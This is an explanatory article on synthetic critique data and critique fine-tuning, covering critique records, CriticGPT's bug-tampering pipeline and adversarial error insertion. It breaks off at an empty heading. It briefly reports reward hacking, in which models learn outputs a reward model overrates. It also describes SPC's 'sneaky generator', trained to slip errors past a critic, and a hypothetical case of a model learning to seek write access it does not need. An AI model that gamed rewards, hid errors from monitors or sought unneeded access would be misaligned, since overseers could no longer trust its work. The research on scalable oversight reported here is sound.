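# Synthetic critique data and critique fine-tuning of language models

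## What critique data is and why it has to be made

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by predicting the next word across a very large collection of documents. Its abilities depend a good deal on the kinds of text in that collection, which usually includes little text that explains what is wrong with a particular answer to a particular question. Developers who want a model to find faults, or to learn from them, therefore have to create such text.

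A critique is an explanation of the faults of a given answer, or a statement that the answer has none. A critic is a model that writes critiques, and a solver is a model whose job is to answer the question itself. A teacher is a model, usually a stronger one, whose outputs become another model's training data. The basic unit of critique data is a record with three parts, as in this invented example:

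| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | A box holds 12 pencils. Maya buys 4 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left? |
| Answer | Step 1: 4 × 12 = 46. Step 2: 46 − 15 = 31. She has 31 pencils left. |
| Critique | Step 1 is wrong: 4 × 12 is 48, not 46. Step 2 subtracts correctly but starts from the wrong total. The correct answer is 33. |

A verdict of "incorrect" would not show whether the solver multiplied wrong, subtracted wrong or misread the question. The critique identifies the error with a claim (4 × 12 is 48) that a reader can check without redoing the whole problem. It is also specific to this answer, and would be wrong if attached to a solution whose first step already gives 48. Most naturally occurring criticism is no longer linked to the specific work it comments on.

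### Why ordinary text holds few critiques

People publish finished work and throw away their earlier attempts, so the web has plenty of correct worked solutions but few of the flawed ones that came before them. *PEER* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents a writing model based on the observation that a text usually starts as a draft, collects suggestions and goes through several changes, but language models train only on the end product. Web crawls, the main source of training text, rarely capture edit histories, and the edits they do capture seldom come with reasons.

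Corrections are plentiful, but they often come without a useful explanation. *Weakly Supervised Grammatical Error Correction using Iterative Decoding* (2018) describes a corpus of 170 million sentences from Wikipedia's revision histories, about ninety times as many as the largest public collection curated for grammar correction held at the time. But when an editor changes 46 to 48, the history records only the two versions and perhaps a comment like "fix". In 2022, Schick and colleagues used Wikipedia's edit comments as stand-ins for explanations and found many of them too noisy. They generated the missing data by training one model to write explanations for edits and another to reverse edits, turning a finished text into a plausible earlier draft.

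Nobody seems to have measured how rare critiques are. The closest measurement is in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), which used a language model to classify 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. It reported that verification (checking a result against what the problem requires) and backtracking (dropping a step and replacing it) both "appear infrequently". This is only indirect evidence about critiques, because both behaviours involve writers checking or revising their own work, not an answer they were given.

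Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) offer a rougher clue in *Organize the Web*. They sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by page format. Comment sections made up 8.3% of it, user reviews 1.9% and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. Any of these could contain critiques, along with much other text. Even 0.8% of the corpus is 1.6 billion tokens, so the absolute number of critiques on the web may be quite large. The claim that critiques are scarce is persuasive, but it is inferred from how people publish rather than measured.

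### Where people do write critiques

Code review comes closest to the record above. Before a change enters a software project, a colleague reads the diff (the listing of changed lines) and comments on it, and the hosting site stores both. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues, 2026) examined 383 pairs of diffs and comments, drawn at random from a widely used dataset of 117,739. Two reviewers judged whether a model could be expected to write each comment after seeing only its diff. For 184 pairs (48%), they decided it could not. In 98 of these, the comment requested no change, often because it was a question or a passing remark. In 61 it depended on something outside the diff, and in 25 it was too vague or unsure to act on. The 61 that depended on outside information are the worrying ones, because a model that trains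 on comments it could not have inferred learns to guess. *Code Review Automation* (2024) reports less noise, about 25% of manually inspected examples, probably in part because its evaluators applied a different standard.

If the sample is representative, roughly 61,000 of the dataset's 117,739 pairs are usable, which makes code the field where natural critiques are least scarce. But the usable pairs are hard to pick out. Centellas-Claros and colleagues used two OpenAI models to sort them, and the better one, GPT-3.5-turbo, reached F1 scores of 0.58 to 0.71 on the usable pairs in its best configurations. (F1 combines the share of selected pairs that are usable with the share of usable pairs that are selected.) Random labelling scored 0.53 to 0.55. Describing the categories of bad comment in the prompt made little difference.

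Question-and-answer sites contain many wrong answers, and their votes show which answers readers disliked. Part of the test set for *Shepherd* (2023), a critic for model-written text, pairs the highest-voted and lowest-voted answers to each of 52 Reddit questions. The votes rank the two answers but don't show what is wrong with the lower-ranked one, which may contain an error or may just be rude. Replies sometimes explain the problem, but if the poster then fixes the answer without noting the change, the criticism no longer matches the text.

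Peer review has a worse form of the same problem. Reviews of scientific papers are long, expert and specific, as a critic's training data should be. But Lu (2026) points out in *From peer review nuances to best practices* that for the 2024 and 2025 rounds of ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine learning conferences, later revisions may have overwritten the drafts that reviewers read. Pairing those reviews with the final papers trains a critic to report faults that the authors have already fixed. These are hallucinated problems, meaning faults that the text being critiqued does not have.

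The revisions are also substantive. Lu compared first and final versions of papers from EMNLP 2025, whose reviewing system keeps both, and found the largest changes in the methods and results. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) avoids the problem by using ICLR 2026 submissions collected after the decisions were public but before revised versions appeared. This approach requires planning ahead and can't recover submissions from earlier years that have already been overwritten.

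Paying people to write critiques avoids all of these problems, but *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) notes that human critiques are expensive and usually scarcer than ordinary task data, which consists of questions with correct answers. One dataset it uses, which pairs flawed plans for everyday tasks with human criticism, has 253 training examples.

### How a model learns from such records

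Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model to reproduce given target texts, which for a critic are critiques. If *x* is the question, *ŷ* the flawed answer, *c* the critique and *θ* the model's adjustable numbers, training changes *θ* to maximise the average of log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*c* | *x*, *ŷ*). This makes the written critique as probable as possible given the question and answer. Developers can exclude the question and answer from the calculation, so that the model isn't trained to reproduce errors such as "4 × 12 = 46".

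In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so no target text is needed. A critic for the pencil problem could receive a high score when a solver that reads its critique answers 33. Akyürek and colleagues trained critics in roughly this way after a first round of supervised fine-tuning.

Many tasks have no known correct answer to check an output against. For these, developers often use a reward model, which is trained to predict a quality score, typically from people's comparisons of two outputs. The reward model then supplies the score during reinforcement learning, but the language model may learn to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

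Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Wettig and colleagues needed format labels for a whole web corpus, but running a very large model over all of it was too expensive. They had a cheaper model label a million pages and then the large model label 80,000, and trained a far smaller classifier to imitate the labels. A model trained this way learns the teacher's mistakes along with its judgment. According to *Critique-RL* (2025), most earlier work on fine-tuning critics also relied on a stronger supervisor to annotate the data, which is costly and hard to scale.

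### Critiques of summaries

Much of the later work starts from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team used topic-based summarisation, in which the writer summarises one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Contractors first wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries on more than 2,000 passages, and the team trained a model on these to write its own summaries. The contractors then critiqued the model's summaries, describing one fault per critique and grading its severity. Finally, they judged whether critiques written by the model were helpful. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

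The training set for this task contained 15,277 critiques and 41,724 judgments of helpfulness. Supervised fine-tuning jointly trained a single model to write answers, judge whether an answer has flaws, write critiques, judge critiques and revise answers.

The researchers then asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary, either unaided or with eight model-written critiques. Assisted evaluators found about 50% more faults. This increase could be misleading, because evaluators might have accepted bad critiques. The researchers therefore also had contractors write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record it. These flaws are inserted errors, as opposed to the natural errors a model makes while trying to answer correctly. The same contractors checked whether other people found the flaws.

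| Measure | Unaided | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which evaluators found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% (± 5) | 45% (± 5) |
| Valid critiques per deliberately flawed summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that the flaw's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The planted flaws are the best evidence here, because somebody knew the right answer in those cases. The last row shows that assistance led to more critiques without noticeably lowering the share that were valid, although over a quarter were invalid either way. Most of the extra faults were minor, and the most common complaint was that a summary had left something out. The model's critiques were still clearly less helpful than human ones. The task was not very hard for people, who needed ten minutes at most, so the experiment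 can't show how much a critic would help evaluators with tasks they struggle to judge on their own.

Saunders and colleagues also gave the critiques back to the model to use in revising summaries. Revising with a critique appeared to work better than revising without one, but only when the researchers generated several critiques and kept the one the model scored as most helpful. Generating several revisions without critiques and keeping the best one appeared to work at least as well.

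Their most discussed result is a gap between the model's ability to recognise a flaw and its ability to state it. To measure this gap, they had the model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated the probability that each answer was flawed, and they kept the answer with the lower probability. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how valid and severe the critiques were, and they kept the answer that fared better. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect flaws that it fails to put into words.

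For summaries, models picked better answers by judging them directly than by relying on their own critiques, and the advantage stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. The same held for a logic puzzle. On six-digit addition and a reading comprehension test, the critiques did better. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and that even large models may hold relevant knowledge they don't express as critiques.

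That reading is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't require it. A model can estimate whether a summary has flaws from hints unrelated to any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest it might recognise the style of a contractor whose work tends to draw complaints. The critique method also gets help from a human check, which makes it look better than it is. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the gap matters in practice because a critic that doubts the answer 31 but can't point to step 1 gives its reader very little to check.

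### Better critics and better solvers

Developers use critique records for two purposes. One is to train a critic that better helps whoever reads its critiques. This was the goal of Saunders and colleagues and of OpenAI's later work on CriticGPT, a critic trained on code into which people had inserted bugs. Such a critic succeeds if it finds real faults without inventing others.

The other goal is a better solver. The training record can be the same, but in use the model gets only the question about the pencils and has to reach 33. In critique fine-tuning, the simplest version of this idea, the solver trains on critiques of supplied answers instead of on correct solutions. *Double-Checker* (2025) uses both. Each of its records contains a question, a first solution and a critique, plus new reasoning and a new solution if the first was wrong. The trained model then critiques its own answers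 as it works.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect that training on marked errors would help a model solve problems. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on synthetic maths problems in which wrong steps were immediately followed by their corrections. These models reached higher accuracy than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. The corrections came without explanations, so the result is only indirect evidence about critiques.

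Training a model to critique may improve its critiques without improving its own problem-solving, or the reverse. A model could become excellent at spotting that 4 × 12 is not 46 in someone else's work and still make the same mistake in its own. It could also get better at solving problems by practising mediocre critiques, since nobody needs to read them.

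## Inserting bugs by hand to train a code critic

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model that learns from human raters' comparisons of ChatGPT's responses. If raters miss a bug, they give broken code the same credit as working code, and bugs become harder to spot as the model improves. To give raters review notes to work from, OpenAI trained CriticGPT from a model in the GPT-4 family (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT takes a question and ChatGPT's Python answer, quotes the suspicious passages and comments on each one.

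Saunders and colleagues planted flaws in summaries to test whether critiques helped people, but they trained their critic on ordinary model-written summaries. McAleese and colleagues later included planted flaws in their training data.

### Planting the bug

In the first step, which the team called tampering, a contractor inserts a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote. The paper's example is a list of lists in Python. The expression `[ [] for _ in range(n) ]` creates n separate empty lists. The shorter `[ [] ] * n` looks equivalent and prints the same result, but it makes n references to a single list, as Tardieu (2003) explained in *Creating a List of Empty Lists*, a post to a Python mailing list. If a program uses the shorter form to set up three school classes and then adds Ann to the first, Ann ends up in all three. The program doesn't crash, and a test with only one class would pass.

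The contractor then describes the bug as if they had caught it in code review. Here they might write, "All n entries point to the same list, so a change to one changes the others." This produces a record like the one for the pencil problem. The contractor doesn't need to be good at finding bugs to make it, because they already know where the bug is.

Finally, the contractor runs an existing critic on the tampered code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three samples. (The samples differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.) This filter is fairly loose, since even a critic that catches a particular bug 80% of the time will miss it at least once in three samples about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%). McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for critics and for the researchers themselves. They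 updated the critic twice during several months of collection, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ordinary ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

A human edit may leave traces, such as a change of style, and a critic could learn to spot those instead of the bug. To check, the team trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size. This rules out crude traces but not subtle ones, since a large classifier might succeed either by understanding the bug or by recognising the contractor's style.

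The classifiers also gave an odd result about the gap between recognising a flaw and stating it, which Saunders and colleagues had studied. In the 10% of cases where McAleese and colleagues' largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's verdict is evidently a poor measure of what a model can find in code, and the team left the size of the gap as an open question.

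The published token totals and average lengths imply a training set of about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. By this count, 56% of the answers were tampered with, although McAleese and colleagues write that "the large majority" of their data came from tampering.

### Why it helps to know the bug

A rater choosing between two critiques of ordinary code must first work out what is wrong with the code, which is the job they needed help with. If they can't, they may prefer the critique that sounds more confident. If both critiques miss a serious bug, the rater may never find out. Many answers have no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little about finding one.

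The contractor who planted the bug then ranks four critiques of the tampered code. Three come from models, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor first rates whether each critique pointed out the planted bug, from 1 ("definitely missed") to 7 ("definitely included"). The remaining questions cover other severe problems that the critique missed, nitpicks (unhelpful small complaints), fake problems, concision and overall quality relative to the other critiques. A rater who already knows that the bug is `[ [] ] * n` can immediately tell that a critique of the variable names missed it.

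Raters also agreed more when they had a known bug to look for. On tampered code, they agreed more about whether a critique identified the bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or reported a fake problem. When they compared the overall quality of two critiques, they agreed little on ordinary low-rated code and much more on tampered code that came with a description of the bug. The two sets of code differ in other ways, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

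Knowing about the inserted bug helps a rater less in judging a critique's other complaints. If a critique catches the shared-list bug and also objects to the error handling, the rater still has to decide whether the second objection is sound. The training signal is therefore clearer for missed bugs than for false reports, which may be partly why CriticGPT still makes so many false reports.

Contractors typically gave their own critiques higher scores than independent raters did, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful than their own. In the final evaluations, McAleese and colleagues made sure no one rated their own critiques. Raters never knew who or what had written a critique.

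The most direct evidence that tampering helps comes from an ablation in which McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of critiques for unmodified code. These critics did much worse on inserted bugs, as expected, but also on natural errors, which their training data should have resembled more closely. The team suspects that disagreement among raters produced a poorer reward model, which produced a poorer critic.

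This result calls for some caution. The team judged these critics only using automated evaluations, with GPT-4 in place of the human raters. If the counts above are right, dropping the tampered answers also removed more than half of the data, and the paper doesn't report whether the team made up for the loss. Tampering probably helped, but it's unclear how much of the benefit came from knowing what the bug was.

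### From rankings to a critic

The rankings train a reward model. In the usual method, the difference between two critiques' scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first:

P(*c*₁ preferred to *c*₂) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)</sup>)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of critiques *c*₁ and *c*₂. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that a rater prefers *c*₁. Training adjusts the reward model to make its predictions fit the raters' choices. McAleese and colleagues trained it on all their critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary comparison data as their computing budget allowed.

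Reinforcement learning then trains the critic using the reward model's scores, on answers from the same dataset. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much the critic changes at each step. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT model it was compared with started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training), which makes it easier to attribute differences between them to the later training.

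After this training, the critic reported fewer false problems on natural bugs than a ChatGPT model that was only prompted to write critiques, but it could also be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues noticed that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A critic trained this way partly learns which bugs contractors tend to insert. If few contractors insert slow database queries, for example, training does little to reward the critic for reporting them.

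The production version of ChatGPT had also received far more data and computing power than the research models. Even on natural bugs, the critic's reports were more accurate and more complete than those of a version of ChatGPT trained on a scale closer to its own. This comparison is better evidence for the value of the critique data than the one with the production model.

### Trading missed bugs against false ones

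A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. The team controlled this trade-off with a search that runs when the critic is in use, which they called Force Sampling Beam Search. It begins by adding the mark that opens a quotation, so the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions, and the search keeps the two with the highest reward scores. It then adds another opening mark to each and samples four continuations of each, for eight new critiques. After three such rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search picks the one with the highest value of

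reward score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

The length modifier is a number that the developers choose. The invented example below shows its effect on three critiques of a program with three real bugs.

| | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passages | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Real bugs caught | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Real bugs missed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| False reports | 0 | 1 | 3 |
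| Reward score | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Total with modifier 0 | **2.0** | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Total with modifier 0.3 | 2.3 | **2.5** | 2.2 |
| Total with modifier 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 | **4.0** |

With a modifier of 0, the search picks the cautious critique A, which misses two bugs. At 0.3 it picks B, and at 0.6 it picks C, which finds every bug but also reports three problems that don't exist. The bonus is the same for true and false comments, so only the reward score discourages false ones. When McAleese and colleagues combined the same search and reward model with ordinary ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive but still contained many spurious claims, so the critic's own training also matters.

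McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, at which CriticGPT highlighted an average of two, three, four or five passages. Most of the reported results use the setting that averages four. They don't know which setting would be best for RLHF, because finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each one.

### How well it found bugs

For comparison, the team paid contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's training data to critique the same code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code and look things up, and they declined only 4% of the tasks. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on this code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the shortfall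 mainly to people writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs. They don't claim that these contractors represent the best human reviewers.

Ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did, so CriticGPT's lead over people can't all come from tampering and critique training. To estimate what the training added, the team trained critics of several sizes and compared how often they and ChatGPT missed an inserted bug. Extrapolating the trend suggested that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT used without the search. (Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from general text, and it uses the most computation.) The team calls the extrapolation naive, and it covers only inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on, so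 it doesn't show that the method is equivalent to 30 times the computation on natural errors.

False reports remained common. One task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with that text, which would also let through a file in "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this security hole, but it also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything else. CriticGPT reported fake problems and nitpicks substantially less often than ChatGPT, but both did so far more often than people.

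Contractors also worked in teams with CriticGPT, starting from its critique, which they could edit, delete from or add to. Many deleted some comments and kept others unchanged, but fewer added their own. The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own critiques, but had fewer false reports. The person's main contribution was therefore to remove bad comments, which depends on recognising them.

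Judging whether a critique of code is right can be hard even for experts. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about a later code reviewer at OpenAI, Trębacz, one of CriticGPT's developers, said that very experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they aren't responsible for. She had dismissed comments on her own code and discovered only after an hour's digging that the reviewer was right. CriticGPT's raters may therefore have counted some real problems as fake and accepted some fake ones as real.

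### The two 63% figures

The paper's abstract gives a 63% preference for model-written critiques over human ones on natural errors. OpenAI's web announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's. Both are correct, since a table in the paper's appendix lists the two comparisons separately and both round to 63%.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Share preferring the first | 69% confidence interval |
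|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unassisted person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT against an unassisted person | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

These percentages are shares of comparisons in which a rater gave one critique a higher overall score, with a tie counting as half a win. They don't measure how many more bugs anyone found. The announcement's opening claim that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time" refers to the last row, so the same caution applies to it. The intervals are narrow partly because they are 69% intervals. A conventional 95% interval would be about twice as wide. For the first row it would run from roughly 58% to 67%, still clearly above the 50% that would mean no preference.

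On natural bugs, CriticGPT beat people and ChatGPT by almost the same margin, which suggests that raters would have been about evenly split between human and ChatGPT critiques. On inserted bugs, both models were well ahead of people. The way the team chose the natural bugs probably explains some of this difference. They came from ChatGPT answers that had received a low score from an earlier rater who pointed out a clear problem, so a person had already caught every one. They were also less severe and easier to spot than the inserted bugs. The test therefore includes few of the natural errors that people tend to miss, which are the ones a critic is most needed for.

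### Answers that a rater called flawless

Another experiment did look for errors that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of the answers were not about code, so this also tested the critic outside its training. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

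The two percentages have different bases, so they don't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. The 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from re-rating "flawless" answers without that selection. If CriticGPT had flagged 250 out of 1,000 such answers and 24% of those had real problems, that would be 60 bad answers, which is also 6% of 1,000. In that case, the critic would have found no more errors than a second rater, but would have needed only a quarter as many reviews.

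The number of flagged answers would settle this, but the paper doesn't give it. It does report that the critiques identified hundreds of errors, so the critic was at least useful for choosing which answers to recheck. Sending people the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores made real problems even more likely and false ones less likely. But the experiment can't separate good critiques from persuasive ones, because the reviewers who saw a critique had no known error to check it against. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem.

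### Short code and an untested assumption

The tampered answers averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% were shorter than about 660. CriticGPT couldn't look at other files or explore a project, and McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread over many parts of a program. They also list the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation, and suggest training models to insert more realistic bugs.

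OpenAI's later code reviewer addresses the problem of length. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can read a project's whole repository and run its code. A GPT-5 model with these abilities caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than it did without them, so some false alarms probably occur because the critic can't see enough of the program.

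Trębacz and colleagues also chose to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They made the opposite choice for the automated checks used in training, where they consider extra false alarms acceptable. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. This suggests the comments were useful, although a programmer can accept a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one.

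Neither project tested whether critic-assisted ratings produce a better final model. For CriticGPT, that would have meant running RLHF with and without the critic and comparing the resulting models' code. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data. They note that this assumption could fail if critics introduce consistent biases of their own. If CriticGPT regularly objected to files opened only for reading and raters accepted the objection, ChatGPT could learn to ask for write access it doesn't need. Raters' scattered mistakes would do less harm, because they don't all push the model in the same direction.

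The team came closest to checking the assumption in an experiment with competition programming problems, where automated tests show which solutions work. It was the only experiment where they could compare people's judgments with a known right answer. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed without running any code. Critiques of both solutions didn't help them significantly. The critic was an early version without the search, and it wrote only one critique per solution, whereas the team had sampled ChatGPT many times to find passing solutions to such hard problems. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this imbalance in computation explains why the critiques didn't help.

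## Errors inserted by models and errors models make on their own

Having people write subtle bugs is slow and costs money, so many developers use models or programs to produce flawed answers instead. Four sources of these answers are common, and they differ in how much a developer knows about each error and how closely the errors resemble real ones.

| Source of flawed answers | What the developer knows | Realism |
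|---|---|---|
| A model told to spoil a correct answer | The place the model reports, which someone has to check | Often simple or implausible, unless patterned on real failures |
| A rule that corrupts one step | The exact place and type | Limited to the types the rules cover |
| A model trained to fool a critic | The place, plus evidence that the change does harm | Subtler as training goes on, but still an altered correct step |
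| Solvers' own failed attempts | Usually only that the final answer is wrong | Real, but specific to the solvers sampled |

### Asking a model to spoil a correct answer

The simplest method is to show a model a correct solution and ask it to insert a mistake and report where it is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used versions of GPT-4 this way to build test sets for *FindTheFlaws*, and needed a lot of human checking. They started with 187 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, physics, finance and other subjects, and kept 95 after reviewing every one by hand. Some of the originals were wrong or too terse to verify, and in other cases GPT-4 hadn't made a reasonable error. Four of the altered solutions still reached the right answer. For a set of very hard science questions, experts changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts. The experts had been asked to make the errors subtle enough to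 fool a non-expert, so many of those drafts may have contained a real error that was too obvious.

Code needs less human checking because tests can confirm a bug. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 put subtle bugs into solutions to programming problems, ran each problem's tests, and discarded any program that passed them all.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, applied the same idea to multi-agent systems, in which several language models, called agents, divide up a task. They started with successful runs and made the agents as close to deterministic as they could, so that a repeat would succeed too. Another model then tampered with the instructions or output of one or more agents, and the team kept only the runs that now failed. This gave 9,533 failed runs in which the faulty agents and the types of error were known. The errors came from a list of 14 types that other researchers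 had compiled from real failures. Models trained on this data also got better at identifying the agent at fault in Who&When, an outside collection of 184 hand-labelled failures, which is some evidence that inserted errors can teach a model about natural ones.

Inserted errors can also be modelled on real failures. In *CORRECT*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) matched each successful run with the most similar human-labelled failure and had GPT-5 adapt that failure's error to the run. Four experts then looked at an equal mix of these runs and real failures, and took 47.1% of the synthetic ones for real. This is close to what guessing would give, so the errors looked realistic to people. But Yu and colleagues used the data to test a method that involves no training, so the result doesn't show that a critic would learn the right things from the data.

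### Corrupting a step by rule

A program can guarantee that an inserted error matches its description, while a prompted model cannot. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, built logic problems from true-or-false facts and rules, and used a symbolic prover to check every step of the correct solution. They then corrupted one step using a template.

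In one example, the rule is that either a character called London grew up near the coast or London learned to navigate by sound, but not both. The first statement is false, so the second must be true. In the corrupted step, the rule becomes "both or neither", which leads to the wrong conclusion that London never learned to navigate by sound.

After corrupting a step, the program recalculates everything that follows from it. In the pencil problem, if a rule changes 48 to 46 in the first step, the second step has to become 46 − 15 = 31, or the solution would contain two errors. For most error types, the prover also checks that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and the program discards the example if it does.

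Some of these errors don't change the final answer. For example, a step may use a fact that the solution hasn't yet established, while the remaining steps still reach the right conclusion. A developer who checks only final answers would miss this error.

Inserting errors limits their variety. Chi and Wang used 11 error types, and three of them (two misreadings of "exactly one", plus confusing "and" with "or") made up 54% of the 20,000 training examples. They trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution but don't write critiques. They tested one on ProcessBench, a collection of model-written maths solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. The F1 score, which combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones, rose from 4.1 for the untrained Llama model to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. Some of what the model learned from synthetic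 logic errors therefore carried over to natural maths errors, but 19.2 is still low, and a model that starts at 4.1 may improve considerably just by learning what the task is.

They also used the scorers to pick the best of eight answers to other logic questions. With Llama, the average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591. The paper reports 0.574 for taking the most common of the eight answers, but the seven individual scores it lists for that method average 0.609. If those scores are right, taking the most common answer worked better than using the trained scorer.

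### Training a model to hide errors from a critic

Errors made from templates don't get harder to detect as the critic improves. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by also training the model that inserts the errors. It used two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. One, the "sneaky generator", learned to turn a correct step of a maths solution into a wrong one, and the other learned to judge steps and explain its verdict. Both were first trained on material from PRM800K, a large set of model-written solutions in which people had labelled individual steps as right or wrong.

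The two models then played against each other. The generator altered a step, and the critic had to say whether the step was correct. The critic scored +1 for catching the error and −1 for missing it, and the generator scored the opposite. A generator could win by making harmless changes that the critic rightly accepts, so Chen and colleagues first tested each altered step. A solver completed the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They accepted the pair only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reached the right answer and none from the altered step did.

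This test needs no human labels, but it is only a proxy. If the solver corrects "4 × 12 = 46" and recovers even once, the test rejects a real error. It could also accept a true step that keeps the solver from reaching the right answer. Still, the test was essential for training the generator. When the team left failed alterations out of the generator's training, only 12.1% of its altered steps passed. With them included, the share rose from 21.5% to 33.6% over the rounds.

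The critic's average accuracy on steps from ProcessBench, half of them right and half wrong, rose from 70.8% before adversarial training to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. Models made the errors in these steps on their own, so training against an adversary did help with natural errors.

The second round worked only when Chen and colleagues matched the newly trained generator with the older critic. The generator fooled the newly trained critic just 13.2% of the time, and a critic trained on those games fell to 72.0%. It fooled the older critic 32.5% of the time, and training on the games from both rounds produced the 77.7%. They suspect that a one-sided game gives the critic nothing new to learn and leads it to overfit.

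On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions from reasoning models, the critic's average rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but only because it raised fewer false alarms. The share of right steps it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, while the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The experiment also didn't include a critic trained for the same number of rounds on more natural errors, so it can't show that an adversary is the better source of errors.

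### Collecting natural errors

Developers can easily collect natural errors by having solvers attempt many problems and keeping the attempts that fail. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), who introduced the SCRIT method in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, had seven models attempt 452,000 maths problems. Filtering left 665,000 solutions, half with a right final answer and half with a wrong one.

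Finding the error in each solution is the hard part, since a wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed. The judgment that a solution is wrong can also be mistaken. Tang and colleagues took their answer key from another model's solutions, and when people checked 100 answers in the key, about 85% were right. Some of the solutions marked wrong were therefore probably correct.

Natural errors are also specific to the models that made them, and they may become outdated as solvers improve. However, variety among solvers seems to matter less than one might expect. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training examples, using solutions from one model instead of seven lowered correction accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

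### Inserted and natural errors compared

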